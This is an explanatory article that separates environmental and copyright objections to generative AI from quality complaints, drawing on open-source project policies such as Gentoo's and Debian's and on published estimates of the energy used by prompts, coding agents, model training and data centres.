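# Environmental and copyright objections to generative AI, considered apart from the quality of its output

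## What are the environmental and copyright objections, and how do they differ from complaints about quality?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code, sound or video on request. It became widely known after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and criticism of it has grown with its use. Much of that criticism is about the quality of the output, such as wrong answers, dull prose and insecure code. Two of the most common objections would apply even if the output were perfect. Critics say that building and running the software uses too much energy and water, and that its makers built it from other people's work without asking them.

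### Basic terms

The program at the core of such a tool is a generative model, which learns patterns from a large body of examples and then produces similar new material. A large language model (LLM) is a generative model for text, including program code. Given a question or the start of a document, it predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time.

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights before release. Roughly, a language model predicts the next fragment of a real text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this step across a collection that may contain trillions of words. Inference is the computation that produces a response whenever somebody uses the trained model,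 and it leaves the weights unchanged. Companies do most training and inference in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of computers. The computers turn the electricity they draw into heat, and many data centres evaporate water to carry that heat away.

Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a novel, a photograph or a piece of source code, the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it for a limited term. It covers the author's expression, such as the specific words, lines of code or composition of a picture, but not facts, ideas or methods. The author can license others to use the work under certain conditions. Most open-source software licences let anyone copy and change the code but require credit to its author, which is hard to ensure when a language model reproduces the code.

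The environmental objection is that making or using generative models is wrong or unwise because of the energy and water this uses and the emissions it produces. The copyright objection is that the models are tainted because companies trained them on people's work without permission, credit or payment. The quality complaint is that the output is inaccurate, dull, insecure or otherwise poor.

### Gentoo's ban

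Gentoo Linux, a version of the Linux operating system maintained by volunteers, is an early and unusually clear example of people listing these grounds separately. The Gentoo developer Michał Górny gave numbered reasons when he asked the project to ban contributors from using ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and similar tools for code, documentation, bug reports and messages. The news site It's FOSS dates this first proposal to February 2024.

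Under copyright, he wrote that companies train nearly all LLMs on huge collections of copyrighted material and do not care about infringement. He added that the tools might well produce material Gentoo "can't legally use". Under quality, he complained of "plausibly looking bullshit". He supposed that the tools could help a careful user, but worried that Gentoo could not count on every contributor to be careful. His ethical objections were the broadest, covering energy waste, layoffs, the exploitation of IT workers, spam and scams, and again the companies' indifference to copyright. He therefore raised the environmental objection only under ethics, but the consent objection under both copyright and ethics.

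The Gentoo Council, which has seven members according to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, approved the ban unanimously on 14 April 2024. The ban, as Górny (2024) announced it, forbids contributors to submit "any content that has been created with the assistance of" language-processing AI tools. It covers only Gentoo's own material, and Górny had conceded from the start that the project could do little about AI use "upstream", in the outside projects whose software Gentoo packages.

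Under the motion, the Council can also revisit the ban if someone makes a case for a tool that "does not pose copyright, ethical and quality concerns", so better output alone cannot reopen the question. The developer of a model that never made mistakes would still have to explain where its training data came from and, presumably, how much energy it used.

The policy still stands. *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (Gloor, 2026) lists operating systems whose maintainers refuse AI-written code, and Gentoo was on the list when Gloor rechecked it on 30 November 2026. Gentoo has also begun to leave the code-hosting site GitHub, and its maintainers gave GitHub's AI assistant as the reason, according to heise online's *Too much Copilot*. Górny wrote in his *2026 Council Manifesto* that rejecting LLMs is important to keeping the Gentoo community "whole and respected".

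His emphasis has shifted, though. In April 2026 he published a long essay, *The pinnacle of enshittification, or Large Language Models*, and deliberately left quality out of the argument. He wrote that people who think the models keep getting better are probably right, but that this is "beside the point". In his view, the tools may be useful, but they are still unethical. The essay complains about quality more than he suggests, citing bug analyses that were entirely wrong and translations that should never have been printed, but his case does not rest on these complaints. In 2024 he had given quality equal weight with his other objections. By 2026 he no longer relied on it, though he was still just as opposed to the tools.

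### Making, running and output

Górny has two separate copyright concerns. He thinks the companies wronged authors by taking their work for training, and that Gentoo might get into legal trouble by accepting a particular piece of the tools' output.

Objections to generative AI can be sorted by whether they concern making the model, running it, or the effects of its output. Objections to the making concern where the company got the data, what it paid the people who labelled the data, and how much energy the training took. Górny's essay adds a problem with data collection that outsiders seldom see. He reports that programs gathering training text from the web have flooded Gentoo's public bug tracker with searches and slowed it for the people who need it. Objections to running the model concern the electricity and water it uses. Objections to the output's effects cover errors, but also spam,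 lost commissions for illustrators, and copied passages. The consent objection concerns only the making. The environmental objection concerns both the making and the running, since training uses a large amount of resources once and inference uses a small amount with every request.

Several software projects have based their rules on the copyright status of LLM output. The maintainers of Haiku, an independent operating system, refuse most LLM-produced content because it comes under "ambiguous or incompatible licenses", as Gloor quotes them. The board of Asahi Linux, which develops Linux for Apple's computers, included a section headed "Illegal output" in its ban. The developers of NetBSD presume any LLM-generated code to be "tainted" and want written approval before anyone adds it. These developers use "tainted" as a licensing term for code that the project may have no right to distribute.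 Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code* nevertheless explained the approval rule as a way to make sure that new features work. That is the quality complaint, and a reader could easily think that NetBSD's developers had made it.

Solving one of these copyright problems may not solve the other. A vendor could add a filter that blocks any output matching existing code, which would reassure a project worried about lawsuits but would not help the programmers whose work was used in training. Conversely, a company could train a model only on code under permissive licences, whose authors had agreed in advance to copying. Górny argues that users of the model still could not meet the authors' one condition, which was credit, because nobody can tell which projects a given output draws on.

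### Two thought tests

A simple way to find out what kind of objection someone has is to ask whether they would still object if one of the problems disappeared.

The flawless-output test is to suppose that every answer is correct, every program is secure, and the prose is as good as anyone could wish. The clean-inputs test is to suppose that the output still has its flaws, but every author has licensed their work for training, for a fee they were happy with, and clean power runs every data centre.

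| Ground | What it concerns | If the output were flawless | If the data were licensed and the power clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental objection | Making and running | Remains | Mostly goes |
| Consent objection | Making | Remains | Goes |
| Quality complaint | Output | Goes | Remains |
| Fear of receiving copied work | Output | Remains | Partly remains |

The fear of copied work is hard to place in the table. Like the quality complaint, it concerns output, but perfect output would not remove it, because a function can run without error and still belong to somebody else. Licensed training data would remove most of the risk, though the requirement to give credit could still cause trouble if the licences kept it. No deal over training data would settle the open questions of whether anyone owns the copyright in machine-written code and what that means for a project that contains a lot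 of it.

Clean power would answer only part of the environmental objection, because data centres would still need water for cooling and their owners would still discard hardware. Flawless output might make the objection stronger, since people would presumably use the models more.

Real disputes come close to both tests. Computer code is the nearest thing to the flawless-output case, because a programmer can run it and quickly find many of its mistakes. In a post called *Codewashing*, the web developer Jeremy Keith says he has more understanding for people who generate code than for people who generate words and images, because invented code is soon noticed. But he disputes that this makes writing software a more ethical use of the models. Being able to find errors more easily doesn't change where the training data came from.

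Libreboot is a less clear example. It is a free replacement for the firmware that starts a computer, and its founder, Lhehaa Rhoeow, dropped a total ban on AI-generated code in November 2026. He had found the ban unworkable because Libreboot builds on another project, coreboot, that accepts such code. According to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026), he remains a severe critic, chiefly over code quality, the loss of skill among developers and the burden on maintainers. But he plans to adopt new code that he suspects AI tools helped to write, provided it meets the project's standards, because it could replace some of Intel's proprietary firmware. His main motive is software freedom, but his condition for accepting the code is about quality. Someone who objects only to poor code has little reason to reject code that meets the standards, while someone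 who holds the consent objection still does.

In July 2026, developers on a mailing list for the Haskell programming language were arguing about a policy on LLM use, and one of them raised the clean-inputs test almost word for word. The participant, who signs as Tom (2026), wanted the policy to state a preference for hand-written code. He allowed that he and others might worry about environmental and social impacts, but said that without those impacts "we'd still be having this conversation". In his view, LLM use affects the code, the documentation and the way contributors deal with one another, regardless of where the electricity comes from.

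Some objections concern something other than the environment, consent or quality, and they survive both tests. In *ethical ai*, Hidde de Vries, who writes about the web, sketched the requirements for an ethical model, including that the vendor neither traumatise nor underpay workers. A model could have licensed data, clean energy and excellent output and still fail that requirement. *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), a personal essay, is mainly about the power of the AI industry, which its author accuses of pushing unwanted tools into search engines and code editors. Better data contracts would not reduce that power, and might well entrench the firms rich enough to sign them.

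### Objectors who grant that the tools are useful

Some people who refuse generative AI on principle go by the label "AI vegan". The label compares them to people who give up animal products, usually because both groups care about the environment and about the treatment of whoever supplies the raw material, which for AI means authors, artists and low-paid data workers. Many also fear that relying on a chatbot will make them lazy or dull their thinking, a concern about their own wellbeing that has nothing to do with energy or consent. The comparison is still helpful because a vegan can agree that cheese tastes good, and a person can likewise refuse generative AI without disputing the quality of its output.

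Many individual objectors sort their reasons much as Górny did. Balaam (2025), in *Why I don't use AI*, gives four: environmental damage, the exploitation of low-paid workers, biased and dangerously incorrect results, and unfair use of creative work. Only the complaint about results would disappear if the models stopped making mistakes. De Vries, in a public note on his own AI use, lists his reasons of utility and ethics under separate headings. William Bowman also considers the standard arguments one at a time in *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026).

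Keith is blunter in *Uses*, a post on his site, adactio.com, where he writes of large language models: "My objection to using them is ethical." He says they "can absolutely be useful", but he does not think their usefulness outweighs the ethical problems in how companies train them. He cites the technology critic Molly White, who had come to the same conclusion.

In her April 2024 essay *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, White reports that when she tried the tools, they helped her find a word on the tip of her tongue, caught real errors in her newsletter and wrote routine code. One script, which converted a list of websites from one file format to another, worked once she changed the file name. She weighs these benefits against the electricity and water the tools use, the badly paid labour behind the data, and training material that companies collected "regardless of copyright or consent",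 and concludes that the benefits "seem to pale in comparison to the costs". She also has a tactical reason for admitting the benefits, arguing that when critics call the tools worthless, readers who have found them helpful stop believing the rest of the criticism.

White's essay also includes complaints about quality, and likens the tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. That comparison is dated, as the models have improved a great deal since 2024. Both she and Keith weigh usefulness against harm. They can object even when the output is good, but a large enough gain in usefulness could in principle outweigh the harm. Górny, who compares the models to asbestos, sounds much less open to that trade-off. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out how many objectors reason in each way.

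In August 2026, the developers of Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, chose among eight texts on a ballot that included both styles of argument (*General Resolution*, 2026). Matthias Geiger proposed to ban LLM-assisted contributions, gave copyright, quality, community and ethics a numbered paragraph each, and acknowledged Gentoo's policy as one of his sources. Holger Levsen based his statement on the climate and mentioned copyright and quality only in passing. He had no concern with the technology itself, which he called "just maths and enough training material", but he considered the damage to the climate a deal-breaker that usefulness could not make up for.

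The developers preferred a text by Marc Haber to both Geiger's and Levsen's proposals. Haber's text neither endorses nor prohibits the tools and holds contributors to the same standards of quality and legality as before. Geiger's ban lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144, while Levsen's statement beat it by 225 to 176. Because Geiger wanted to forbid LLMs and Levsen only encouraged people to avoid them where practical, these results don't show that climate concerns persuade more Debian developers than copyright concerns do.

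## How much energy does it take to use a model and to train one?

The strength of the environmental objection depends partly on how much electricity the models use. Few companies publish this, so most figures for particular models are outsiders' estimates. Google has measured its chatbot's energy use, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has recorded how much energy it used to build a family of models. Coding agents probably use hundreds of times more energy per request than chatbots, but the companies that run the leading agents have published no measurements.

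The energy used by a single request is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and a thousand make a kilowatt-hour (kWh). Training uses enough energy to be measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), which are a thousand kWh each, or gigawatt-hours (GWh), which are a million kWh each.

### Google's measurement of a text prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot used 0.24 Wh of electricity in May 2025. Earlier researchers had mostly tested models that anyone can download or estimated the energy use of commercial systems from the outside. Elsworth and colleagues work at Google, so they could measure the machines that were serving the public.

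Google's researchers listed every model behind the Gemini app, including the minor ones that sort prompts and rank answers, and identified the machines that ran each one. They then measured the power each machine drew at its power supply, and logged how many hours it spent on a model and how many of those hours it stood idle. To include cooling and other losses, they multiplied the result by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so this overhead adds 9%. Finally, they divided each model's energy by the number of prompts it answered.

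| Component | Energy per median prompt (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines, ready for surges and breakdowns | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | 100% (after rounding) |

The result depends heavily on what the researchers include. When they counted only the working AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the figure fell to 0.10 Wh. That narrower count resembles a laboratory benchmark, in which the chips are always busy. Even the wider count covers only text, not image or video generation, and leaves out training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own device.

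The researchers estimate the emissions at 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. About 0.023 g comes from electricity, and 0.010 g comes mainly from making the hardware.

Google also reported that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Better models cut energy use 23-fold, and fuller use of the machines cut it a further 1.4-fold. Reported emissions per prompt fell even more, 44-fold, largely because Google's clean-energy purchases lowered the emissions it counted for each unit of electricity.

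### Criticisms of the figure

The published median is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy measured for the middle prompt. The researchers calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and lined up the day's prompts in the same order. They then took the average for whichever model answered the prompt in the middle. A demanding prompt to a light model is therefore counted at that model's average, and the heaviest models barely affect the result as long as they answer a minority of prompts.

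Google could therefore lower the figure sharply by moving just over half of all prompts to a smaller model, even if the rest used as much energy as before. This may explain some of the 33-fold fall, since the researchers list smaller models such as Gemini Flash among its causes.

Preferring the median was reasonable because a few prompts with very long texts, or prompts to little-used models, can pull the mean far above what a typical user's prompt needs. But total energy is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts, so nobody can work out Gemini's total consumption from the median.

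Simon Couch, who writes software for working with language models, complained in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that Google's figure for the median prompt lacked detail. He asked how long the prompt and its answer were, which model answered it and whether the figure included web searches. He had the same complaint about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in June 2025, without giving a method, that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, also noted that Google's paper does not precisely define "prompt". The news site The Decoder objected more to Google's comparison of a prompt to nine seconds of television, which it called "classic PR" because the real impact comes from billions of prompts a day.

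The emissions figure also depends on an accounting choice. In 2024 the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 g of CO2-equivalent per kWh. Elsworth and colleagues used 94 g, following the market-based method, which credits Google with the clean power it had bought by contract. Under the location-based method, which uses the grid average, the median prompt would emit about 0.09 g, three times the published amount.

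A short text prompt uses little energy. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them, as far as possible, to cover the same equipment. Five independent estimates for the default models of large chatbot services, including Google's, lay between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh per prompt. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, provided one of the five. It modelled a large, efficient service and found a median of 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The figure of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request, which people still sometimes quote, is outdated. It comes from a 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries, who assumed older chips and an older model.

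Companies have disclosed little since Google's paper. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* repeats the 33-fold and 44-fold reductions, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. The French company Mistral AI had published an analysis in July 2025 which estimated that a 400-token response emits 1.14 g of CO2-equivalent but did not give the energy used. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Anthropic publishes no per-prompt or per-token figures. When Bahi searched in late October 2026, no provider had published measurements for its leading video generators or agents.

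### From a hundred short prompts to one long task

Someone who sends a hundred median Gemini prompts a day uses 24 Wh a day, or about 8.8 kWh a year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives the average American household's use as about 29 kWh a day. A year of prompting at that rate takes about as much electricity as the household uses in seven hours. The year's emissions come to about 1.1 kg by Google's accounting and 3.4 kg at the grid average. A typical American petrol car emits 3.4 kg in eight or nine miles.

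This sum holds only for short exchanges of text. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that the energy needed for a given AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year. But it found that making videos, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than generating simple text.

Suppose one of the hundred daily prompts becomes a task of this kind. If it uses a hundred times as much energy as each of the others, the yearly total doubles to about 17 kWh. If it uses a thousand times as much, the total rises to about 96 kWh, and that single daily request accounts for 91% of it. The number of prompts someone sends is therefore a poor guide to their energy use.

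Bahi derived a reference value for each kind of task by taking the median of the most relevant estimates.

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

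The values for video and agents fit the IEA's "hundreds". The value for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, is only 14 times that of a short chat answer, although its range extends to 100 times. The evidence for all three values is weak. Nine of the ten estimates for reasoning come from a single modelling study. The video estimates come from open models and differ by a factor of more than 200, and the agent value comes from one man's records of his own use.

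A small share of heavy requests can account for most of a service's energy use. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that total energy use can more than double if one query in ten involves long reasoning.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that has a language model read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until the task is finished. After each step, the program sends the model the entire session history again, with the latest result added. Providers avoid much of the repeated computation by caching intermediate results, but the model still uses energy to read from the cache for every new token it generates. No provider discloses how much, and most of the disagreement about agents' energy use comes from this lack of data.

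Couch made an early estimate in January 2026 from the logs of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He started from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o used 40 Wh to answer a query of about 100,000 tokens. To divide this between input and output, he assumed that energy use followed the same ratios as Anthropic's prices. Anthropic charged five times as much for an output token as for a fresh input token, and a tenth as much for a cached token as for a fresh one. He arrived at 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens, 1,950 Wh per million output tokens and 39 Wh per million cached tokens.

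By this method, his median session used 41 Wh over 24 calls to the model, and his median working day used 1,300 Wh, which he compared to running the dishwasher an extra time. In a footnote he called the assumption about prices "pretty silly", since prices also reflect business strategy. But when he scaled up his energy per dollar to Anthropic's revenue as a rough check, he got about 85 megawatts, close to an outside estimate of more than 80 megawatts for the company's inference.

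The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather used agents more heavily and got higher figures, which he reported in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). Over eight weeks, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion processed tokens. About 96% of the tokens came from the cache, and only 0.4% were output. He estimated that this used 170 kWh of electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh per day. Counting each prompt as an ordinary chat message would have given 0.3 kWh for the whole period.

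At that rate, Hausfather's use would take about 1.1 MWh a year, a tenth of an average American household's electricity. He put the emissions at 370 kg of CO2-equivalent at the US grid average, or roughly 2% of an average American's total. For someone who uses agents this much, the energy is no longer trivial, although flying and driving still matter more.

The most detailed study of agent use so far shows how uncertain the figures are. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which came to 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens, about 95% of them read from the cache. EcoLogits, an open-source calculator that bases its estimate on output and ignores the length of the input, gave a figure of about 10 kWh. The paper's own model, which includes the energy of reading the cache, gave about 250 kWh.

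Those two estimates come to 13 Wh and 330 Wh per task. Applying Couch's factors to the same tokens gives a total of about 67 kWh, or 90 Wh per task. The lowest estimate is almost certainly too low for long sessions, because it assumes that processing the context takes no energy. But the highest relies on a formula that the researchers had tested only on short requests, with about a hundredth as much text as the engineer's, and they accept that it is towards the top of the plausible range. The true figure seems most likely to be between the two, which would mean that an agent task uses roughly one or two hundred times as much energy as a chat message.

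Vartziotis and colleagues also found that the amount of cached text grew about fivefold over a session, because the history of earlier tasks carried over into each new one. They estimated that starting a new session for every task would have saved up to 60% of the energy. Using a smaller model would save more. Anthropic's large Opus models needed about ten times as much energy as its small Haiku model to process the same tokens, though the small model might need more attempts.

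Small models that run on a user's own computer use far less. *AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents that run on such models, tested one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. An attempt could involve 50 or 60 calls to the model, and a failed attempt used about 3 Wh, or 3% of the charge in a large laptop battery. The agent fixed 18.8% of the bugs. If its successful attempts used about as much energy as its failed ones, it used around 16 Wh for each bug it fixed.

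Developers still rely on Couch's rough factors to estimate the energy used by the leading commercial models. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a scientific software package whose core was built with Claude Opus 5.5 over 15 days in October 2026. It uses Couch's factors to estimate the energy this took, because Anthropic had published none.

### Building Olmo 3

Developers can account for the energy used in training much more exactly if they publish their records. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives such an account for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's family of open language models, which have 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Both sizes come in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length before answering.

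The researchers measured the power draw of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation, at intervals of less than a second. They multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and other computing equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2 to cover cooling and other losses. To get emissions, they multiplied the resulting energy by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which was 0.332 kg of CO2 per kWh at their data centre in Texas:

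Emissions = GPU power × time × 1.74 × PUE × carbon intensity

For example, a thousand GPUs that draw 600 W each for 30 days use 432 MWh. Multiplying by 1.74 and 1.2 gives about 900 MWh for the whole data centre, or about 300 tonnes of CO2 at 0.332 kg per kWh. The 600 W figure is realistic, since the institute's GPUs drew slightly more during the main part of training.

Developing Olmo 3 used about 12.3 GWh in total and caused about as much in emissions as a year of electricity for 847 American homes.

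| Source of emissions | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 15% |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 | 65% |
| Generating artificial training data | 675 | 16% |
| Making the hardware | 172 | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 | 100% |

Most of the energy went into models that the institute never released. Experiments and failed runs took 82.2% of the GPU time, excluding time spent generating data, compared with about half in the institute's earlier work. Reporting only the final runs, as most developers do if they report anything, would understate the impact about fivefold. The pattern also seems to hold for commercial developers. Epoch AI researchers used financial data to estimate that final runs account for only 10–23% of the research computing at three AI companies.

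Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its experiments used 49% of the GPU time. Later stages, in which the developers trained the models on selected data and taught them to follow instructions and reason, used the other 51%. These later stages involve a lot of trial and error, and experiments made up more than 91% of the computing in each.

The "thinking" in the paper's title refers to the energy used to teach a model to reason. After the training stages that the two versions share, the larger Think model took another 98 MWh to train and the Instruct model less than 6 MWh, a 17-fold difference. The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training program rewards correct answers. Generating those attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, took 87% of the Think model's extra energy. The final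 runs for the shared base model used much more, 1,515 MWh. The gap between the two versions would matter more to a developer who relied more on reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards, and no comparable account exists for a leading commercial model. Ostrovsky writes that the final training run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. In *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, Pachot and Petit (2026) give rough estimates of 102 GWh for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 1.3 GWh for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They infer these figures from assumptions about each model's size and training data, and warn that the figures are not measurements. The 80-fold gap between two leading models probably reflects those assumptions more than any real difference.

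Older figures for single training runs still circulate, but they are now mainly of historical interest. A review by Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, lists 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes of carbon emissions for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. For BLOOM, a model of similar size, it lists 433 MWh but only 25 tonnes, which shows how much emissions depend on the local grid. The final pretraining run alone took 1,423 MWh for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has less than a fifth as many weights as GPT-3.

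### Spreading training over use

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh excludes the energy used to build the model. One way to include it is to divide the training energy by the number of prompts the model answers before its owner retires it. If a company used 50 GWh to build a model and people sent it 100 billion prompts, each prompt's share would be 0.5 Wh, about twice the energy used to answer a median Gemini prompt. These numbers are illustrative but plausible. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's users were already sending a billion messages a day in December 2024, and at that rate they would send 100 billion in a little over three months.

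Each prompt's share of the training energy depends heavily on how much the model is used. If training took 50 GWh, the share would be 0.05 Wh over a trillion prompts and 50 Wh over a billion. A widely used model can therefore have a small footprint per prompt even if its training took an enormous amount of energy, while a little-used one may never answer enough prompts to bring its share down. The 12.3 GWh that went into Olmo 3 is enough to answer about 51 billion median Gemini prompts.

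If the 50 GWh training figure covered only the final run, and experiments took another 200 GWh, as the proportions for Olmo 3 suggest, the share would rise from 0.5 Wh to 2.5 Wh. Ostrovsky includes a share of development energy in Epoch AI's estimate for free chatbots, about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message. An American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

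Dividing training energy by the number of prompts assigns the same amount to a one-line question as to a long agent task. Dividing it by tokens or inference energy would assign far more to heavy users, who arguably get more out of the model. Each method gives an average. Sending one more prompt to a finished model uses no more training energy, though strong demand may encourage the company to train the next one.

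### Making the chips

Manufacturing the hardware also causes emissions, and these are the least well documented because GPU makers do not publish the figures. Morrison and colleagues used a rough estimate from earlier research of 0.013 kg of CO2-equivalent per hour of GPU use, assuming a four-year life. This comes to about 450 kg over the lifetime of a GPU that runs continuously. In the example of a thousand GPUs running for 30 days, manufacturing would add about 9 tonnes to the 300 tonnes from electricity.

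Hardware made up 4% of Olmo 3's emissions but about 30% of those from a median Gemini prompt. Much of the difference comes from Google's market-based accounting, which lowers the emissions counted for electricity but not for hardware. At the grid average of 345 g per kWh, hardware would account for about 11% of the Gemini prompt's emissions.

Making the hardware also accounts for a larger share of emissions when the electricity really is cleaner. On Sweden's grid, which emits about 35 g per kWh, the electricity for Olmo 3 would have caused about 430 tonnes of emissions, roughly a tenth of the actual amount. Making the hardware would still have caused 172 tonnes, more than a quarter of the total. If the institute replaced its GPUs after two years instead of four, those 172 tonnes would double.

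## How much do AI data centres add to electricity demand, emissions and local costs?

*Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the IEA (Spencer and Singh, 2026), estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kWh, of electricity in 2025. That was slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity demand. Their use grew by 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In the agency's central projection, data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand.

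### AI's share

These totals cover everything that data centres do, including streaming films and storing company records. Spencer and Singh therefore count "AI-focused" data centres, which hold large numbers of GPUs and similar chips, separately. Electricity use at these sites rose by 50% in 2025, and they expect it to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the data-centre total and about 0.5% of the world's electricity. AI-focused sites would account for about two-thirds of the growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030.

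Even this 150 TWh is not all used for generative AI, because the same chips also run search and recommendation systems.

The IEA builds its totals from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. It estimates a server's average power from what the server draws at full load, what it draws when idle, and its utilisation, the share of its capacity in use:

Average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

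A server that draws 10 kW at full load and 3 kW when idle averages 7.2 kW at 60% utilisation, or about 63 MWh a year. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.3, it accounts for about 82 MWh. This method counts training, failed experiments and idle machines along with prompts, without requiring an estimate of the energy per prompt. However, it relies on assumptions about server utilisation, and data on the sector are patchy.

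*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report of June 2026, gives similar totals. It puts data centres' consumption at 448 TWh in 2025 and 945 TWh in 2030, with AI's share rising from about 20% to 40%. The report does not independently confirm the earlier totals, because its 2030 projection comes from the IEA's 2025 report. Its figure for AI in 2025 comes from the research firm Gartner, and its total for that year matches the one in a forecast by Gartner (2025). Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University who had no part in the report, praised it for considering carbon, water, land and environmental justice together, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres* (2026).

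| Source | All data centres, 2025 (TWh) | AI, 2025 (TWh) | All data centres, 2030 (TWh) | AI, 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Singh | 485 | about 150 | 945 | 465 |
| Gartner | 448 | 93 | 980 | 432 |
| Aczel and colleagues | 448 | 93 | 945 | 378 |

The two estimates of AI's electricity use in 2025, 93 and 150 TWh, probably differ because Gartner counts servers designed for AI, while the IEA counts whole sites that contain many such servers.

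Demand may be growing faster than these projections. Gartner (2026) forecast in June that data centres would use 565 TWh in 2026, 26% more than in 2025, and that AI servers would account for 31% of it. The IEA's projection for 2030 assumes growth of only about 14% a year. The IEA kept that projection almost unchanged because it expects shortages to slow construction. A new transformer takes two to three years to arrive and a gas turbine about five, and the IEA thinks the shortage of memory chips could last until at least late 2027. Its four scenarios range from 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030, and from 942 to 1,637 TWh in 2035.

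### Two carbon figures

Aczel and colleagues estimate that data centres' electricity use caused emissions of 189 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2025 and will cause 399 million tonnes in 2030. The IEA expects only about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of the power sector's emissions, even though it expects data centres to use 1,193 TWh that year, a quarter more than it projects for 2030.

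Most of the difference comes from emissions per kWh. Dividing emissions by electricity gives 0.42 kg per kWh for Aczel and colleagues in both 2025 and 2030, so they assume the world's electricity gets no cleaner in those five years. The same calculation gives 0.29 kg for the IEA in 2035. At 0.42 kg, the IEA's 1,193 TWh would cause about 500 million tonnes of emissions.

The two estimates also cover slightly different emissions. Aczel and colleagues include other greenhouse gases, while the IEA's *AI and climate change*, a page from its 2025 report, counts only carbon dioxide from generating the electricity and leaves out backup generators. This cannot explain much of the gap, because both start from nearly the same emissions per kWh. The IEA's estimate for 2024, about 180 million tonnes from 416 TWh, comes to 0.43 kg per kWh. Aczel and colleagues' use of a world average for an industry concentrated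 in the United States and China also makes little difference. By their figures, American electricity is 18% less carbon-intensive than the average and Chinese electricity 21% more, and these differences roughly cancel out when weighted by where the data centres are.

A constant 0.42 kg is probably too pessimistic for the grid as a whole, but extra demand does not always draw on an average mix of power stations. Aczel and colleagues note that the owners of Virginia's coal-fired Clover Power Station have put off its retirement until 2045 as data centres push up demand. If new data centres keep many such plants open, the average will understate the emissions the data centres cause.

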